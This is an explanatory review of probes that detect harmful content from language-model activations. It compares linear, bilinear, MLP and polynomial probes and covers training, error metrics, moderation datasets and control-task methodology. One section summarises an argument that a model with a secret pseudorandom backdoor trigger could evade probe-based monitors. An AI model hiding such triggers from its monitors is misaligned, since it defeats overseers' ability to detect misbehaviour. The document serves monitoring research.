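# Linear, bilinear and MLP probes for detecting harmful content in language-model activations: expressiveness, cost and transfer across datasets

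## How a probe detects harmful content

A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activations of a larger neural network as input. Researchers and developers attach probes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, to detect harmful content, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or abusive language in a reply. The activations are numbers that the model computes while processing text. The probe converts these numbers, rather than the text itself, into one score, and a high score marks the text as probably harmful. Google already uses probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

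Probes differ in how they compute the score. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A bilinear probe also multiplies inputs in pairs, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a small neural network. Bilinear and MLP probes can represent more complex functions than linear probes, but it is an open question how much more harmful content they detect, and on which data.

The linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied what each layer of an image-recognition network contributes. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of successive layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The classifiers' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A later layer cannot hold more information about the photograph than the layer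 before it, so the falling error means that later layers arrange the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the information is present.

### From a prompt to a verdict

A crude filter might block the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is harmless because it is about stopping a computer program. The example comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024).

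The language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to each token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Layers also pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation for "process" can reflect that "Python" came before it.

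Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, set out the remaining steps for harmful prompts. In one of their test models, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, each activation has 5,376 entries. If the Python question comes to eight tokens, layer 40 yields a matrix of 5,376 rows and eight columns. Mean pooling averages the eight columns into a single vector *z* of 5,376 entries. The linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

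s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₃₇₆z₅₃₇₆

The probe therefore consists of 5,377 numbers. A sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score s into an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. If the Python question scores −2, its probability of 0.12 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the chatbot answers as usual.

A probe can combine information across tokens before or after scoring. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations and then compute one score, whereas Kramár and colleagues score every token and average the scores. For a linear probe, both procedures give the same number, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. If a probe squares its inputs or passes them through a neural network, the order can change the score. Averaging gives every token equal weight, so a single harmful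 sentence barely changes the average of a long document. Some probes instead keep only the highest token score, and an attention probe learns during training how much weight to give each token.

Researchers must also choose which layer to probe, and they usually do so by trial. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model. Oldfield and colleagues tried linear probes at several depths of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta with 28 layers, and their F1 scores (defined below) ranged from 82.8% at layer 20 to 84.6% at layer 12. The gaps between probes of different shapes are often no bigger than this 1.8-point difference, so we can learn little about shape from a comparison that also changes the layer.

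### Training the probe

Training starts with prompts that people or other models have labelled harmful (1) or harmless (0). The researcher runs each prompt through the language model once, saves the pooled activation from the chosen layer and pairs it with the label. Training then uses only these pairs and updates only the probe's weights, leaving the language model unchanged.

The standard way to train a linear probe is logistic regression, which finds the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty averaged over all the training prompts. The penalty is −ln *p* for a harmful prompt and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, where *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. If the probe gives a harmful prompt a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average most. Alain and Bengio pointed out that the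 problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Probes with hidden layers lack this guarantee, and two training runs on the same data can end with different weights.

A probe with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in its training set. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Oldfield and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training data for validation, tried six strengths of this penalty and kept the probe that did best on the validation data.

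In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a toxicity probe on only 500 examples. They gave toxic internet comments to Gemma 3 1B, let it write replies of up to 64 tokens, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply, not the prompt. They then rescaled each entry to zero mean and unit variance and fitted a regularised logistic regression. After training one probe for each of the model's 34 layers, they kept the one at layer 20, which best separated toxic replies from the rest on validation data, and used another 50 examples to set its threshold. An existing text classifier, rather than people, labelled the replies, so the probe learned to reproduce that classifier's labels, including its errors.

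### The alternative: a second language model

The main alternative to a probe is a separate language model used as a classifier. This can be a general model instructed to label each request as safe or unsafe, or one fine-tuned for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Rao and colleagues' WildGuard. The second model has to process the whole text itself, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues note that a second model about as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service.

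However, a probe is less flexible than an instructed classifier. A developer can change what the classifier flags by rewriting its instructions, but changing a probe's standard of harm requires relabeling the training data and retraining the probe. A developer also cannot simply move a probe to another language model, because that model's activations have a different meaning.

Developers can also combine a probe with a larger model in a cascade. In the version Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe scores every input and compares the score with two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one trigger a flag, and only those in between go to the larger model for a decision.

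### Counting the errors

Suppose a probe has processed 2,000 test prompts, half of them harmful, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it misses, 10%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 900 out of 920, or 97.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 93.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

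All of these depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would flag fewer of the 20 harmless prompts and miss more of the harmful ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold, so it cannot be calculated from a table like this one. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5.

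Half of the test prompts were harmful, but harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic, so a 2% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, the same probe still catches 900 of them, but it also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless requests. That makes 19,980 false alarms, about 22 for every harmful request caught. Precision drops from 97.8% on the test prompts to 4.3%, and F1 drops from 93.8% to 8.2%. To reduce false alarms to one per harmful request caught, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%.

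This arithmetic affects how developers set thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the false-negative rate on attacks. Oldfield and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout, and Wehner and Fritz used the value that gave the highest accuracy on their 50 examples. Error rates from the three papers would therefore not be directly comparable even if the probes were of the same kind.

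### One dataset or two

Researchers can test a classifier on held-out examples from its training dataset (an intra-dataset test) or on a dataset that was collected or labelled separately (a cross-dataset test). The cross-dataset test is usually much harder. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, to classify toxic text and tested it on real chatbot queries. It reached an F1 of 72.1% when trained on queries from the same source, but at most 51.6% when trained on any one of six older toxicity datasets, and 42.7% when trained on a mixture of all six. RoBERTa classified text rather than another model's activations, so these figures don't measure how well probes transfer, but probes face the same problem.

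Seven datasets recur in research on harm probes:

- WildGuardMix, by Rao and colleagues, has 86,759 training items and a test set that human annotators labelled. Language models wrote most of it, and many of its prompts are jailbreaks, which use role-play or other tricks to get round a model's safety training.
- BeaverTails, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct pairs of a question and an answer.
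- ToxicChat has 10,166 queries that real users typed into a demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023.
- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), lists 510 harmful behaviours, 200 of them plain text requests, for testing whether attacks can make a model comply.
- OpenAI-Moderation accompanies *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, by Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022). Its 1,680 texts, not all of them prompts, cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.
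- XSTest tests for exaggerated caution with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, like the one about the Python process.
- OR-Bench is a larger collection with a similar aim, made up mainly of harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse.

Moving from one dataset to another changes several things at once, most visibly wording and length. Questions in BeaverTails average under 14 words, while a jailbreak in WildGuardMix may combine a request with up to seven different tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor transfer in their experiment to style, since people on social media state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and the toxicity is often implicit.

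The share of harmful items also differs, from 7% in ToxicChat to about 31% in OpenAI-Moderation, 55% in BeaverTails and 100% in HarmBench. If the error rates of the invented probe above stayed the same, its F1 would fall from 94% to 83% on a test set with ToxicChat's proportions. Because HarmBench has no harmless items, a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score.

Datasets differ in their rule for what counts as harmful, and this is the hardest difference to spot from a table of results. BeaverTails labels the question and answer together, so a question about making methamphetamine counts as safe if the answer defuses it. In most other moderation datasets, the question would be labelled harmful whatever the answer. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation system that works from written policies, relabelled part of BeaverTails under a single policy. Most of the labels that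 changed did so because of this rule or because the harm categories did not match. A probe that has only the question's activations cannot always match the BeaverTails labels, because the same question can appear once as safe and once as unsafe, and the probe must give both the same score. Oldfield and colleagues, who also trained probes on BeaverTails, call its labels a noisy proxy for harmful prompts.

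Annotators disagree even when they apply the same rule. The crowdworkers who labelled BeaverTails agreed on safe or unsafe about 82% of the time. In WildGuardMix's test set, annotators' agreement on prompt harm was 0.55 by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Some of a probe's errors would therefore count as correct under a different group of annotators' labels.

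## What linear, bilinear and MLP probes can represent

A pooled activation *z* is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, or 5,376 dimensions in Gemma 3 27B. A probe divides this space into a harmful and a harmless region, separated by a decision boundary where the score equals the threshold. The probe's formula determines which boundaries are possible, and training selects one of them.

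### Formulas and boundaries

The linear probe's score is s = w₀ + w·z, where w·z is the weighted sum of the entries of z. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Raising z₁ by 1 adds w₁ to the score, whatever the other entries are.

In a bilinear probe, the effect of one entry depends on the others. The most general version has a weight for every pair of entries. Oldfield and colleagues use a cheaper, low-rank version:

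s = zᵀAᵀAz = (a₁·z)² + (a₂·z)² + … + (a_R·z)²

Here A is a matrix with R rows, a₁ to a_R, each as long as *z*. The probe computes R linear scores, squares them and adds up the squares. R is called the rank, and Oldfield and colleagues set it to 64. (In linguistics, a bilinear probe often scores a pair of different word vectors, whereas here both vectors are the same activation.)

Squares are never negative, so this score is at least 0 and the sigmoid turns it into a probability of at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag every prompt. Subtracting a constant fixes this by making the boundary an ellipsoid, with only prompts outside it flagged. The ellipsoid extends without limit in any direction that A maps to zero. The bilinear probe for Gemma has 344,129 parameters, 65 more than the 64 × 5,376 entries of A, which is consistent with one coefficient for each of the 64 squares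 plus a constant. If some of those coefficients are negative, the boundary can also be saddle-shaped.

A purely quadratic probe gives *z* and −*z* the same score, even with a constant added. If harmful prompts cluster around some point and harmless ones around its negative, a linear probe separates them easily but a purely quadratic one cannot. The formula then needs a linear term, which an offset inside the square can provide, because (a₁·z + b)² = (a₁·z)² + 2b(a₁·z) + b².

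An MLP probe with one hidden layer of K units has the score

s = c + v₁ReLU(w₁·z + b₁) + … + v_K ReLU(w_K·z + b_K)

where each w is now a whole vector of weights, and ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit computes a linear score and replaces negative values with 0. The total is therefore linear in any region where no unit switches on or off, and the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles. With enough units, these pieces can approximate any continuous boundary. The MLP probe that Oldfield and colleagues trained on Gemma has 1,382,147 parameters, which works out at 257 hidden units.

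Their own proposal, the truncated polynomial classifier (TPC), adds powers to the linear probe:

s = w₀ + w·z + λ₁(u₁·z)² + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)² + (64 cubes) + (64 fourth powers) + (64 fifth powers)

Each degree has its own 64 directions and coefficients, and the coefficients can be negative. If the calculation stops after w·z, the TPC is exactly the linear probe. Using powers also reduces the number of parameters. A general cubic formula has six separate weights for the product of z₁, z₂ and z₃, one for each order of the factors. Raising a single sum to the third power makes these six weights equal. Oldfield and colleagues found that this symmetric form needed far fewer parameters than one that multiplies three different sums, and performed about as well.

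They train the TPC one degree at a time. Logistic regression fits the linear part, which then stays fixed while they train the quadratic part to correct its scores. They then fix the quadratic part and train the cubic part, and so on up to the fifth degree. When they trained all degrees together, the polynomial was unreliable if truncated to a lower degree. Training by degree also means that the linear probe and the degree-2 TPC share their data, layer, pooling and linear weights, so any difference in their scores must come from the quadratic part or the way it was tuned.

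Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason for choosing polynomial probes. Two language models with identical outputs can store the same information in different coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove, under some technical assumptions, that at the last layer these coordinates differ only by an affine map (an invertible linear transformation plus a shift). They then look for families of probes that work equally well in both sets of coordinates and whose score is a weighted sum of finitely many fixed functions. Only polynomials up to a given degree meet both conditions. MLP probes meet the first but not the second, so they are excluded by definition, and the theorem is no evidence that polynomials detect more harmful content than MLPs. The theorem also applies to the last layer, while harm probes usually read a middle one, where Lee and Kondor note that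 the affine relationship may hold only approximately.

### A rule that no line can follow

Suppose an activation has two entries, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, and a prompt is harmful when their product is +1.

| a | b | Label | (a + b)² − 2 | \|a + b\| − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | harmful | +2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | harmful | +2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | harmless | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | harmless | −2 | −1 |

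No linear probe gets all four cases right. The scores of the two harmful cases are w₀ + w₁ + w₂ and w₀ − w₁ − w₂. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2w₀, must be positive too. The scores of the two harmless cases also add up to 2w₀, but both must be negative, so 2w₀ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

The quadratic score (a + b)² − 2 classifies all four correctly. So does the MLP score |a + b| − 1, which uses two hidden units, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b), that sum to |a + b|. The two probes have almost the same boundary in this example. Each flags everything outside a diagonal strip, with edges at a + b = ±1.41 for the quadratic probe and ±1 for the MLP.

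Lee and Kondor tested the example experimentally by mixing *a* and *b* into vectors of 64 entries. Over five runs, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 50.1%, about chance. A quadratic probe that used all pairs of entries scored 100%.

If a third entry, *c*, holds the product of *a* and *b*, a linear probe can ignore *a* and *b*, use *c* as its score and get every case right. The layers of a language model compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, so a later layer may well contain such an entry, or a direction that serves the same purpose. A linear probe can therefore succeed on a rule that looks nonlinear if the model has already combined the relevant features.

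Researchers can look for the layer where a concept becomes readable. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) fits a linear probe at every layer for toxicity and other concepts. It defines the "belief point" as the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most. This rise does not show what the model computed at that layer, and the computation need not have been a product.

The example also suggests that a quadratic term should help least at layers where the model has already combined the relevant features. When Oldfield and colleagues probed several layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the TPC was within 0.3 F1 points of the linear probe at layers 8 to 12 and 1.0 to 1.3 points ahead at layers 16 and 20. Perhaps the model has formed the relevant combinations by layer 12 and later rearranges them to predict the next word, but differences this small are weak evidence for that.

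### Are concepts directions?

The main theoretical argument for linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) summarises it as the claim that concepts are encoded as directions in representation space, and credits the formal version to Park and colleagues (2024). If harmfulness is one of these directions, a linear probe can detect it by learning that direction, and squared terms and hidden units add nothing.

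Some versions of the hypothesis allow a concept to occupy more than one dimension. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, describes concepts as forming linear subspaces. It also cautions that a model may not use a concept that a probe can decode. This matters less when a probe is only used to detect harmful content than when it is used to study how the model works.

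The best-known evidence against the strict, one-direction version comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that cannot be broken down into separate single directions. They found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months, such as working out which day comes a given number of days after another.

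If the days of the week lie on a circle, a linear probe can pick out Monday, or Saturday and Sunday together, because a straight line cuts off one arc. It cannot pick out Monday and Thursday without also including the days between them on one side of the circle. A quadratic curve can cross the circle four times and cut off two separate arcs, and each additional degree allows one more arc. Lee and Kondor confirmed this pattern on artificial data with labels that alternate around a circle. For every number of arcs N from two to eight, polynomials of degree N − 1 performed at chance, and those of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on new points.

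Researchers also dispute how much of the circle the model uses. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded how the later layers and the output changed. They changed little near each day and much more between days, as if there were seven separate states. In about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. Clock time, which might have filled the gaps, lay almost entirely along a different axis. The seven days therefore form a ring, but the points between them may not represent anything.

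The weekday results show that some features have more than one dimension. They do not show whether harmfulness is one of these features, because neither paper covers harm.

### Capacity and the size of the training set

A more flexible formula needs more data. In a space of D dimensions, a hyperplane can fit any labelling of up to D + 1 points in general position, meaning points with no accidental alignments. With Gemma's 5,376 dimensions, a hyperplane can therefore fit any labelling of up to 5,377 such points. For twice as many points, 10,754, it can fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

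A linear probe on Gemma could therefore fit 500 random binary labels perfectly. Wehner and Fritz used 500 examples for their toxicity probe, though on a smaller model. With only 500 examples, a perfect training score is no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

A full quadratic probe has 14,458,753 parameters: a constant, 5,376 linear weights, and one weight for each squared activation and each distinct pair of activations. The table compares this with the probes that Oldfield and colleagues trained on Gemma. It assumes 69,407 training prompts, 80% of WildGuardMix's training set.

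| Probe | Parameters | Parameters per training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,377 | 0.08 |
| Bilinear, rank 64 | 344,129 | 5 |
| TPC, degree 5 | 1,381,889 | 20 |
| MLP, 257 hidden units | 1,382,147 | 20 |
| Full quadratic (not trained) | 14,458,753 | 208 |

By this count, every probe except the linear one has more parameters than examples. But the count overstates how flexible a probe is after regularisation. A probe needs large weights to give a confident score to a point very close to the boundary, so a penalty on large weights favours boundaries that stay away from most points, even if they misclassify a few. If all activations lie within 10 units of the centre and the hyperplane must stay at least 1 unit from each, it can fit arbitrary labels on only about 100 points, however many dimensions there are. A heavily regularised quadratic probe can therefore be less flexible in practice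 than a linear probe with no penalty.

Regularisation also complicates comparisons between probes. Oldfield and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for the linear probe, but 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the probe) for the nonlinear ones. The nonlinear probes therefore had more chances to do well on the validation data. The researchers did not test any of the probes on small training sets, where they expect the nonlinear ones to need stronger regularisation.

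Lee and Kondor give a clear example of a quadratic probe that overfits. They tested whether probes could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number, as in "the dog barks". Agreement is a product rule like the one above, since singular goes with singular and plural with plural. The input was a list of 60 scores from simple linear probes, 30 for each word. On the largest model they tried, Pythia-410m, a linear classifier on these scores had an AUROC of 0.755, a full quadratic 0.872 and a rank-1 quadratic 0.955. The full quadratic can represent everything the rank-1 version can, but it did worse because it had almost memorised the training data, where its AUROC was at least 0.995.

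This only appears to conflict with Oldfield and colleagues, who found that rank-1 TPCs often failed to beat the linear probe and who recommend a rank of at least about 32. The two papers define rank differently. In Lee and Kondor's version, a rank-1 term multiplies two different weighted sums, while in the TPC it squares a single one, and writing one such product generally takes two squares. The inputs differ even more. Lee and Kondor's classifier received 60 numbers that already described grammar. When they trained linear and bilinear probes on the raw activations instead, the AUROC fell 20 to 32 points short of the rank-1 result. The bilinear formula could express the rule, but the probe did not learn it from inputs with so many irrelevant entries.

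### Rules that a probe can represent but not learn

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that an MLP can represent certain rules that it cannot learn from examples, however it is tuned. The argument concerns a model that misbehaves on a secret set of prompts chosen by a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the function's secret key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random bits.

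Suppose a probe trained on labelled prompts could correctly classify 60% of new prompts as inside or outside the set. It could then be used to distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. A tester would label prompts with an unknown function, train the probe on some of them and check its predictions on the rest. If the function were truly random, about half the predictions would be right, so 60% accuracy would indicate a pseudorandom function. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish the two, so no such probe exists.

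The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. If they do, the result holds for every probe that can be trained efficiently, and replacing a linear probe with an MLP only improves the fit to the training set.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, reports that a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify a pseudorandom function, but finding that function takes too much computing time. It also reports that, if factoring large numbers is hard, circuits five layers deep can compute such functions. Most MLP probes have a single hidden layer, so this doesn't show that a probe of ordinary size could represent one.

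A larger gap in the argument is that the proof treats the model as a black box that receives prompts and returns answers, while a probe reads the model's internal state. A model that behaves differently on secret prompts must compute whether a prompt is one of them. If the result appears in the activations, like the entry *c* in the example above, even a linear probe can read it. Haralambiev assumes that the model's weights conceal this computation, and conjectures that the proof's result extends from the black box to the real network.

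Ordinary harmful text is far from this worst case. Linear probes reach F1 scores above 80% on WildGuardMix, but no probe could do better than guessing on held-out prompts if the labels were pseudorandom. The theorem is more relevant to a model with a deliberately hidden trigger. Haralambiev accepts that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler than the worst case, and that nobody knows how complex real triggers are.

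### Do harm labels need products?

Two yes-or-no features allow 16 labelling rules, and a linear probe can represent all of them except the product rule above and its reverse. If the features take values of +1 and −1, a probe that flags positive scores can use a + b − 1 to require both features, or a + b + 1 to require at least one. A linear probe can also use a negative weight to handle an exception, such as "kill" being alarming unless the target is a computer process. The same applies to the rule in BeaverTails that a harmful question counts as safe if the answer defuses it.

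A rule needs a product of two features when one feature can make an example better or worse depending on the other. Refusal, for example, is right when the request is harmful but a mistake when it is harmless. Lee and Kondor built a label that covers both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They gave each classifier two scores, one for the risk of the prompt and one for refusal in the response. The linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.906 and the rank-1 quadratic classifier 0.976. If all four combinations of risk and refusal had been equally common and equally clear-cut, the linear classifier's AUROC would have been about 0.5. Real data are rarely so balanced, so a linear probe can do fairly well even on a label defined by a product.

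Longer policies can also require products of features. Suppose a policy prohibits instructions for making weapons and requests for a named person's home address, and a probe uses four features: weapons, instructions, named person and home address. The harmful prompts "How do I make a grenade?" and "Where does [name] live?" contain the first two and the last two features, respectively. The harmless prompt "Did Leonardo da Vinci design a crossbow?" combines a weapon with a named person, and "How do I change my home address at the bank?", also harmless, combines instructions with a home address. Each pair contains every feature exactly once, so a linear probe gives both pairs the same total score and cannot score both harmful prompts above a threshold and both harmless ones below it. A quadratic probe can, by adding the product of the weapons and instructions features to the product of the named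 person and home address features.

Real moderation policies have many clauses like these, but a linear probe can still represent such a clause if the large language model already has a direction for it, as it may for "asks how to make a weapon". We cannot work out from theory which combinations a given layer already contains, or how often prompts like the one about Leonardo appear in real traffic. Even if a quadratic probe clearly outperforms a linear one on held-out prompts, that does not prove that the label needs products, because a linear probe at another layer might do just as well.

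## Tests with random labels: what the model encodes and what the probe learns

If an MLP probe classifies more prompts correctly than a linear probe on the same activations, the language model may encode harmfulness in a form that only the MLP can decode. Or the activations may mostly encode which words the prompt contains, and the MLP may have learned from its training labels which words go with harm. Its accuracy could be the same in both cases. Researchers who study how language models represent grammar encountered this problem early, and they mainly address it with a second task that uses random labels.

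### Random tags for real words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on ELMo, an early language model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding sentence. Their simpler task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives one word's vector and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or plural noun.

They then built a control task with the same inputs and the same 45 tags, but assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred. If "run" was assigned the adjective tag, it was labelled an adjective in every sentence of the training and test data. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag during training. On words that weren't in the training data, it can do no better than chance. Selectivity is the probe's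 accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

The harder task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on. In "greed can blind love", the head of "love" is "blind". The control version randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

A linear probe cannot do this second task. For a word with vector hᵢ and a candidate head with vector hⱼ, its score would be w·hⱼ + u·hᵢ. The term u·hᵢ is the same for all candidates, so the probe would choose the same head for every word in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore used a bilinear probe with the score hⱼᵀAhᵢ, which multiplies entries of one word's vector by entries of the other's. The bilinear probes in harm detection take a single pooled activation, so the results below provide little evidence about them.

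The MLP probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Without regularisation, the accuracies (in per cent, rounded) were:

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Finding the head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
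| Finding the head | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Finding the head | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the MLPs gained 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may come from the MLP's greater capacity rather than from any additional information it extracts from ELMo. On the harder task, the MLPs were clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe, but they learned the random rules about as well as the real grammar. The bilinear probe was not very selective either. The paper's text gives its selectivity as 16.7, but the results table lists that figure for a version with dropout.

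These results depended heavily on how the probe was regularised. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular regularisation method at the time, slightly raised accuracy on random tags.

On the head-prediction task, the one-hidden-layer MLP scored 3.3 points higher than the bilinear probe without regularisation and 3.4 points higher with dropout. With weight decay chosen for high selectivity as well as accuracy, it scored 90.5%, against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. An MLP with two hidden layers scored higher than the bilinear probe in all three settings. Whether a bilinear probe or a small MLP scores higher can therefore depend on how they are regularised.

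Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the linear and MLP taggers. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. They suspect that the MLP combined two separate features, the plural ending and the word's status as part of a name. If so, its ability to combine features led to some errors as well as improvements.

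Accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because the identity of a word is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracts tags by prompting the language model, and its method reached 74.48% on random tags. By selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. If each word has a fixed random label, a representation that identifies the word already contains most of what the probe needs.

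### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is the number of bits by which a representation R reduces our uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

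H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We cannot calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper bound, because it equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound.

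The entropy of English part-of-speech tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The best of 50 MLPs trained on vectors from BERT, a language model from 2018, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the vectors contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe that left 0.5 bits would have lowered this bound to 3.11 bits, underestimating what BERT encodes. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned the task, because the probe can only learn the task from information in the representation.

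Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since people learn words by memorising them. They point out that the best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, so the task is an odd stand-in for language.

Their argument implies, awkwardly, that a perfect probe would reveal facts about English but nothing about BERT, and they accept this. BERT almost certainly produces different vectors for different sentences, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Representations differ in how easily a probe can extract that information, but the paper does not define ease of extraction.

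The same paper compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory fastText cannot contain more information than BERT. Yet in Turkish, with about 38,000 training words, the best MLP left less uncertainty with fastText (0.23 bits) than with BERT (0.36 bits). *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information as what an observer can learn from a finite amount of data. Under that definition, processing can increase information, so a later layer can contain more of it than an earlier one.

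### Accuracy against complexity

Some of the same researchers proposed a compromise in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which reports accuracy and complexity together because using either alone leads to absurd results. Favoring only simple probes makes an encoding that only identifies the word look better than BERT, and favoring only accurate ones turns probing into ordinary work on building a better tagger.

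"Pareto Probing" trained 50 networks for each language, task and representation, with between zero (a linear probe) and five hidden layers. It also trained each network on shuffled labels and measured the network's complexity by its accuracy on that training set. The networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and simplicity form the Pareto frontier, which shows how much accuracy rises with complexity.

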